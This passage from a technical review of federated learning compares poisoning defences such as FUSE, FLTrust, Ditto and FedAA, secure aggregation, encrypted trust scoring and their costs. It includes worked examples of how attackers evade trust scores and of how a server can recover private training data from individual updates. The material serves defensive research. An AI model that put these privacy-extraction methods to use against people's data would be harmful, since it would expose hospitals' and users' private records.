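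FUSE computes a separate reference direction for each class. It then tests whether an update could be a mixture of these directions in non-negative amounts. Suppose the direction for the common disease is (2, 0) and the one for the rare disease is (0, 2). E's update is 2.5 times the rare direction, so it fits perfectly. A and B fit too, as mixtures of both. C's update cannot be built from these directions at all, and the closest match to D's leaves 64% of its squared length unexplained. FUSE first rejects updates that need implausibly large amounts of these directions, then those with the worst fit.

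In the experiments, FUSE used 20 labelled examples per class. On the three image datasets, it rejected at most 1.7% of updates from the honest clients with the highest losses and at least 96% of malicious updates. BOBA, an earlier method that also treats honest updates as mixtures of classes, rejected almost as few honest updates but at most 37% of malicious ones. *BOBA* (2022) had already argued that existing rules suffer from selection bias when clients hold different classes, but the method was not designed for the updates of unequal length that q-FFL produces.

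FUSE protects clients from wrongful exclusion and preserves q-FFL's performance fairness, but it assumes that honest clients differ only in how much of each class they hold. A hospital whose scanner changes how every disease looks would violate this assumption. On news articles, under the attack "A little is enough", FUSE also rejected 68% of updates from the honest clients with the highest losses and none of the malicious ones. An attack that stayed within the mixtures FUSE permits lowered FUSE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 65.6%.

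### Personal models

A client that loses influence over the shared model can still be well served if it has a model of its own. Ditto, from 2021, trains a shared model $w^*$ in the usual way and also gives each client $n$ a personal model $v_n$, which minimises

$$F_n(v_n) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert v_n - w^* \rVert^2$$

The setting $\mu$ determines how closely each client's personal model must follow the shared one. With $\mu = 0$, each client trains alone, and with a very large $\mu$, every client effectively uses the shared model. Suppose the model has one parameter, which is 0 in the shared model, and an unusual client's own loss is $\tfrac12(v-3)^2$. The parameter in that client's personal model is then 2.73 with $\mu = 0.1$, 1.5 with $\mu = 1$ and 0.27 with $\mu = 10$.

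A small $\mu$ also limits the damage when attackers corrupt the shared model. If they push the shared parameter to −6, the client's parameter moves only to 2.18 with $\mu = 0.1$, but to −1.5 with $\mu = 1$. But a small $\mu$ also means the client learns less from the others, so Ditto relies on each client having enough data to train a decent model itself.

Ditto improves performance fairness but does nothing about wrongful exclusion. If the shared model never learns about E's rare disease, E may still have a good model, but the next hospital to see such a patient will not. Ditto also averages the clients' models by default, which leaves the shared model exposed to poisoning. In tests by He and colleagues, it withstood one attack, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 falling only from 86.7% to 84.9%, but its accuracy collapsed when more than 20% of clients reversed and enlarged their messages. These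 tests come from a team with a rival method, and they don't show how Ditto would perform with a more robust way of building the shared model.

Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang (2025), in *FedTilt*, extend Ditto with a tilted loss, which can favour either high or low losses:

$$\tilde R(t) = \frac{1}{t} \log\Big( \text{average of } e^{t\,\ell} \Big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. Take three examples with losses of 1, 1 and 4. In an ordinary average, the last example supplies a third of the weight. With $t = 1$, it supplies 91%, which helps if it is a neglected case, and with $t = -1$ only 2%, which helps if it is corrupt. One setting cannot do both.

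FedTilt uses separate settings for classes and for examples within a class. A positive tilt between classes gives more weight to those the model handles badly, while a negative tilt within each class ignores the examples it handles worst. The aim is even performance across clients and across the classes on each client. The method assumes that corrupt examples are a minority within each class, so it would not help if an attacker had relabelled a whole class.

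A third setting controls fairness between clients, and it can make attacks worse. At its extreme, the server chooses the global model that minimises the greatest distance to any client's model. In the first example of a poisoned average, where four honest clients sent about 1 and an attacker sent −29, this would give −13.9, compared with −5 for FedAvg.

Zhang and colleagues state that the best fairness and the best robustness cannot be achieved together, but they infer this from how FedTilt's settings behave, and this is little evidence about methods that use other information. Their convergence theorem also requires both tilts within a client to be positive, the combination they rate as low in robustness.

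### Learning the weights from a balanced test

FedAA uses a small labelled dataset on the server to weight the clients. It first keeps the clients whose models are closest to the rest, then uses a neural network to set their weights. The network learns by trial and error, with the combined model's accuracy on the server's data as its reward. If those data contain equal numbers of each class, giving more weight to clients with classes that the model has not learned can raise the reward.

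The balance of the server's data matters more than the amount. With 10 images per class on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 84.2% and the variance between clients was 0.023. When He and colleagues added 90 more images to each of two classes, accuracy rose to 85.5%, but the variance rose to 0.043. No class had fewer images than before, so scarcity cannot explain the higher variance. On MNIST, the same imbalance made no difference.

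FedAA's first step can undo this protection. An honest client with rare data is likely to be far from the others, so FedAA may discard it before the network can give it any weight. In one set of tests, 20% of clients were malicious and FedAA kept only 30% of all clients, so it excluded at least 62.5% of the honest ones in each round.

Accuracy stayed high in those tests, probably because clients adapted the shared model to their own data before the team tested it. In another MNIST experiment, the shared model recognised digits 5 and 9 only about 65% of the time. That limits its accuracy on a balanced test to about 93%, yet the reported MNIST accuracy is about 98%. As with Ditto, local training may hide what the shared model failed to learn.

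FedAA's robustness is also uncertain. It assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and that honest models are closer to one another than to malicious ones. When Sun and colleagues tested it with updates scaled for q-FFL, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 22% under the worst attack, half of FLTrust's. A careless set-up seems unlikely, because Xiaojin Zhang, one of FedAA's designers, also worked on that study. However, the scaling may have put FedAA at a disadvantage by making honest clients with high losses look more distant.

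## What does a deployment give up to score individual updates?

FLTrust, RFFL and FUSE score clients one at a time, so the server has to read each client's update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) designed a version for phones in which the server learns the sum of the updates and nothing about any one of them beyond what the sum reveals.

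### Learning only the sum

Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients want to send 20, 30 and 45, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that -48 becomes 52. The first and second clients share the mask 57, the first and third share 12, and the second and third share 81. If the earlier client in each pair adds the mask, the three clients send 89, 54 and 52. These numbers look random, but they add up to 195, which wraps around to the true total, 95.

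A real update needs a mask for every parameter, and clients first have to round their values to integers. When a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) explains that clients share pieces of the masks' secrets in advance, so that the others can reconstruct them if enough clients remain. The protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues tolerates a third of clients dropping out. It multiplies communication by 1.73 with 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, and by 1.98 with 16,384 clients and about 17 million parameters.

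In the FLTrust example with two honest clients and two attackers, secure aggregation would show the server only the sum, (21, −70). Its cosine with the server update is 0.29, so the server might suspect a problem, but it could only accept or discard the whole round. It also couldn't ask clients to calculate their own trust scores, because an attacker would report a score of 1. In *RFLPA*, Mai, Yan and Pang describe existing poisoning defences as incompatible with secure aggregation for this reason.

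### What a server can read from one update

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to extract private information from updates. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a client's training data. Property inference looks for general facts about the data, such as whether they include a certain disease. Gradient inversion reconstructs the training examples.

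Simple division sometimes recovers a training image from a client's update. Suppose the client takes one training step on one image, and every pixel feeds directly into the network's first layer. For each unit in that layer, the step changes the weight on a pixel in proportion to the pixel's value, and changes the unit's offset by as much as it would change the weight on a pixel of value 1. If the offset changes by 0.02 and a weight by 0.012, the pixel's value was 0.012 / 0.02 = 0.6. With a batch of images, the same division gives a weighted mixture of them, which is harder to interpret.

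The last layer of a client's update can reveal how common each class is in the client's data. For example, if an update to an untrained model with ten classes raises the offset of class 5 by 0.40 times the learning rate, the formula given earlier implies that half of the client's data is in class 5. If the client is a hospital and class 5 is a disease, the server learns what share of the hospital's cases have it. FUSE is designed to estimate something similar by fitting an update with a mixture of class directions.

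Secure aggregation protects small groups less well. If four hospitals average their updates, any three can pool their own updates and work out the fourth's from the average. Kasyap and colleagues also cite work in which the sum itself leaked private information.

### Computing a score without reading the update

An operator can split the information between two servers that don't collude. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025), the first server holds each update with a random mask added, plus an encrypted copy of the mask. The second holds the decryption key.

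Suppose client A's update is (3, 4), its mask is (10, −7) and the server's reference is (2, 0). The first server sees only the masked update, (13, −3), whose dot product with the reference is 26. It can compute the encrypted mask's dot product with the reference without decrypting the mask. The second server decrypts the result, 20, and subtracts it from 26 to get 6, the dot product of the update and the reference. A similar calculation gives the update's length, 5, so the cosine is 6/(5 × 2) = 0.6, the same as in ordinary FLTrust. The second server learns the length and the score but not the update. If the two servers colluded, they could remove the mask and read the update.

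*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) also hides the score from the second server, which decrypts only a noisy version of it.

PRoVeFL uses two or more servers and assumes that at least one is honest. Its version of FLTrust has five steps.

1. The servers create a shared encryption key, which they can use to decrypt only if all of them cooperate. They also create an encrypted random multiplier $r$ that none of them knows.
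2. Each client splits its update into one part per server, encrypts the parts multiplied by $r$, and publishes a commitment to every entry, which lets the servers check one another's work.
3. Each server multiplies its part by the server update, entry by entry, without decrypting it.
4. The servers check and jointly decrypt the products, then add them up to get each client's trust score, multiplied by $r$.
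5. They use the scores to compute the weighted average under encryption. The multiplier cancels because the weights are divided by their sum.

The published protocol appears to reveal much more than the scores. Suppose a client sends (3, 4), the server update is (2, 1) and $r$ is 7. The decrypted products are (42, 28). The servers know their own update, so they can divide by it to get (21, 28), which has the same direction as the client's update. According to the privacy proof, each entry looks random because $r$ is random, but the same $r$ multiplies every entry, so it doesn't hide the ratios between them. Kasyap and colleagues also add noise to stop colluding clients from working out $r$, but keep it small enough to preserve the order of the values. Adding up the products before decrypting them would avoid this leak but require more encrypted computation.

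The commitments are a second weak point. A client commits to an entry $u$ by publishing $g^u$, where $g$ is public. Finding $u$ from $g^u$ is infeasible if $u$ could be any of an enormous range of numbers, but a parameter change has few possible values. If clients rounded each entry to 16 bits, anyone could calculate all 65,536 possible commitments and look up each entry.

The published score also does not divide by the length of the client's update. In the earlier example, A and D both had a cosine of 0.6, but D's update was 20 times as long, so D would get 20 times A's weight. This may be an error in the write-up, because accuracy in the CIFAR-10 tests fell only slightly from about 90% when 40% of clients were malicious.

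### Running time and traffic

*An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (2025) compared FLTrust with FedAvg under secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute together on data none of them can read. The paper used FLTrust because earlier work on SAFEFL, a framework for private and robust aggregation, had found it the easiest rule to run this way. With the fastest of four protocols, 50 rounds took 4.0 hours for FedAvg and 14.0 hours for FLTrust, which also needed 14 times as many communications.

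At that speed, the shortest training run in FLTrust's original experiments (1,000 rounds) would take nearly 12 days. The FedAvg baseline was 3.5 times as fast, but it also ran under secure computation, so the slowdown compared with ordinary averaging would be larger.

Kasyap and colleagues measured the traffic for a 100,000-parameter model with a setup of two servers. The table lists this traffic in gigabytes, and its second column is for a simple limit on the length of updates.

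| Clients | Length limit | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.220 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.030 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.180 |

FLTrust takes much less work than the two older rules because it compares each client's update with one reference instead of with every other client's update. But with 200 clients, it still needs about 100 times as much traffic as the length limit does.

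Clients also have to upload more data. In a separate test with a limit on the size of each entry, every client sent about 10 MB for 100,000 parameters and 20 MB for 500,000. Without encryption, at four bytes per parameter, the updates would take 0.4 MB and 2 MB, so encryption multiplied the upload by 10 to 25. PRoVeFL's headline speed-ups over two earlier systems, up to 100-fold and 10-fold, also come from this simpler test and don't apply to FLTrust.

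Shorter vectors reduce the overhead of secure computation. *Enhancing Security and Privacy in Federated Learning using Update Digests* (2024) compares short digests of the updates and reports that this cuts the overhead by three orders of magnitude. An attacker who knew how clients compute the digest might be able to make changes that the digest doesn't capture.

Encryption also doesn't correct a rule that misjudges unusual data. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) reports that earlier private defences fail when clients' data differ. If FLTrust wrongly gave a hospital a score of zero, nobody could inspect the hospital's update to find out why. *SLVR* (2025) instead validates updates on other clients' private data under secure computation. This removes the need for public data and could cover rare cases, but malicious clients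 may supply some of the validation data.

### Scoring updates of large models

A model with 7 billion parameters produces an update of 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. FLTrust can process these updates one at a time, so the server only has to hold its own update, one client's update and a running total, which take about 42 GB regardless of the number of clients. RFFL compares every update with the finished aggregate, so the server must either store all the updates until the aggregate is ready or receive them twice. FoolsGold keeps a full history for each client, which would take 1.4 TB for 100 clients. Encrypted scoring is much further from handling a model of this size, since the largest model in the PRoVeFL tests had 818,000 parameters.

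*H+* (2025) warns that cosine similarity takes a lot of computation for large models and tends to zero in high dimensions, so a server may fail to recognise honest clients. The cosine does tend to zero for unrelated vectors, and for two random vectors it is typically about 0.002 with 270,000 parameters and 0.00001 with 7 billion. Honest updates, however, are related. If two updates share a component of length 1 and each has its own noise of length 3, their cosine is about 0.1 in any large model, which is easy to distinguish from chance.

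Low scores for honest clients help an attacker who knows the server update. Suppose there are 80 honest clients and one attacker whose trust score is 0.71. By the earlier formula, the attacker can push the model sideways by 1.5% of the server update's length if honest clients score 0.4 each, and by 5.7% if they score 0.1 each.

Clients often train only small additions to a large model, called adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million, so storing and comparing updates takes much less memory and computation.

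But a cosine between adapter updates can be misleading, because the model depends on the product $BA$. Suppose $B$ and $A$ are single numbers that start at 0 and 1. The server changes them to 1 and 2, which adds 2 to the model's weight. An attacker changes them to −0.5 and 4, which subtracts 2. The two updates are (1, 1) and (−0.5, 3), with a cosine of 0.58, so FLTrust would give the attacker a good score even though its update has exactly the opposite effect on the model from the server's.

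The server could compare the products instead. It doesn't have to build the large matrices, because the dot product of $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$ is

$$\sum_{i,j} (B_1^\top B_2)_{ij}\,(A_1 A_2^\top)_{ij}$$

which only involves matrices of 8 by 8. If the adapter was not zero at the start of the round, the server needs a few such sums to compare the changes.

Perifanis and Pavlidis's fine-tuning experiments don't establish how well trust scores work with adapters, because their clients trained a layer that is an ordinary set of weights rather than a product of two matrices.

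### A few hospitals or a million phones

*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes training among organisations from training across phones and other devices. Most of the differences in the table come from it.

| | Organisations | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Two to a few hundred | Often millions |
| Participation | Most rounds | Perhaps once in the whole of training |
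| Identity | Known and lasting | Usually no identifier |
| Records between rounds | Practical | Generally impractical |
| Computing and connection | Often a data centre | Limited |

Reputation suits organisations much better. A hospital that takes part in every round soon has a long record, and it can't easily return under another name. A contract can require it to keep training logs and allow audits, and can make it liable for deliberate damage. A low reputation can then trigger an audit instead of automatic removal.

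Such a consortium could also use FLTrust, with a root dataset that covers every member's speciality. Two members with opposing interests could run the servers for encrypted scoring, and the extra traffic would matter less between data centres. If the contract and the law allow the server to see individual updates, the members could skip encryption, but they would have to accept that the server could make the inferences described above.

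Phones provide almost no history on which to base a reputation, and their identities are easy to fake. FLTrust fits better because it needs no history, but the operator would have to let a server read individual updates or find an independent organisation to run a second server. An upload 10 to 25 times as large could also exclude people with slow connections.

A less demanding option is to combine secure aggregation with a limit on the length of each update. Kasyap and colleagues describe several systems that enforce such limits without revealing the updates. A length limit didn't stop PoisonedFL when there were many fake clients, so this option also needs checks on new devices.

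The operator could also run secure aggregation in groups and give each group's sum a trust score. With groups of 50 phones, about 95% of groups would contain no attacker if 0.1% of phones were malicious, and 61% if 1% were. At 20%, almost every group would contain at least one. Group scoring seems a reasonable compromise for a large system in which attackers are rare. It hides each phone's update in a sum of 50, but a low score would penalise every honest phone in the group.

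None of the papers on FLTrust, CFFL, RFFL or the encrypted systems described above reports a production deployment. In 2021, Wang and colleagues listed real applications of federated learning at Google, Apple, WeBank and elsewhere, but didn't mention trust scores or reputations in any of them. Companies have little reason to publish how they detect attackers, so some may use such scores without disclosing it.
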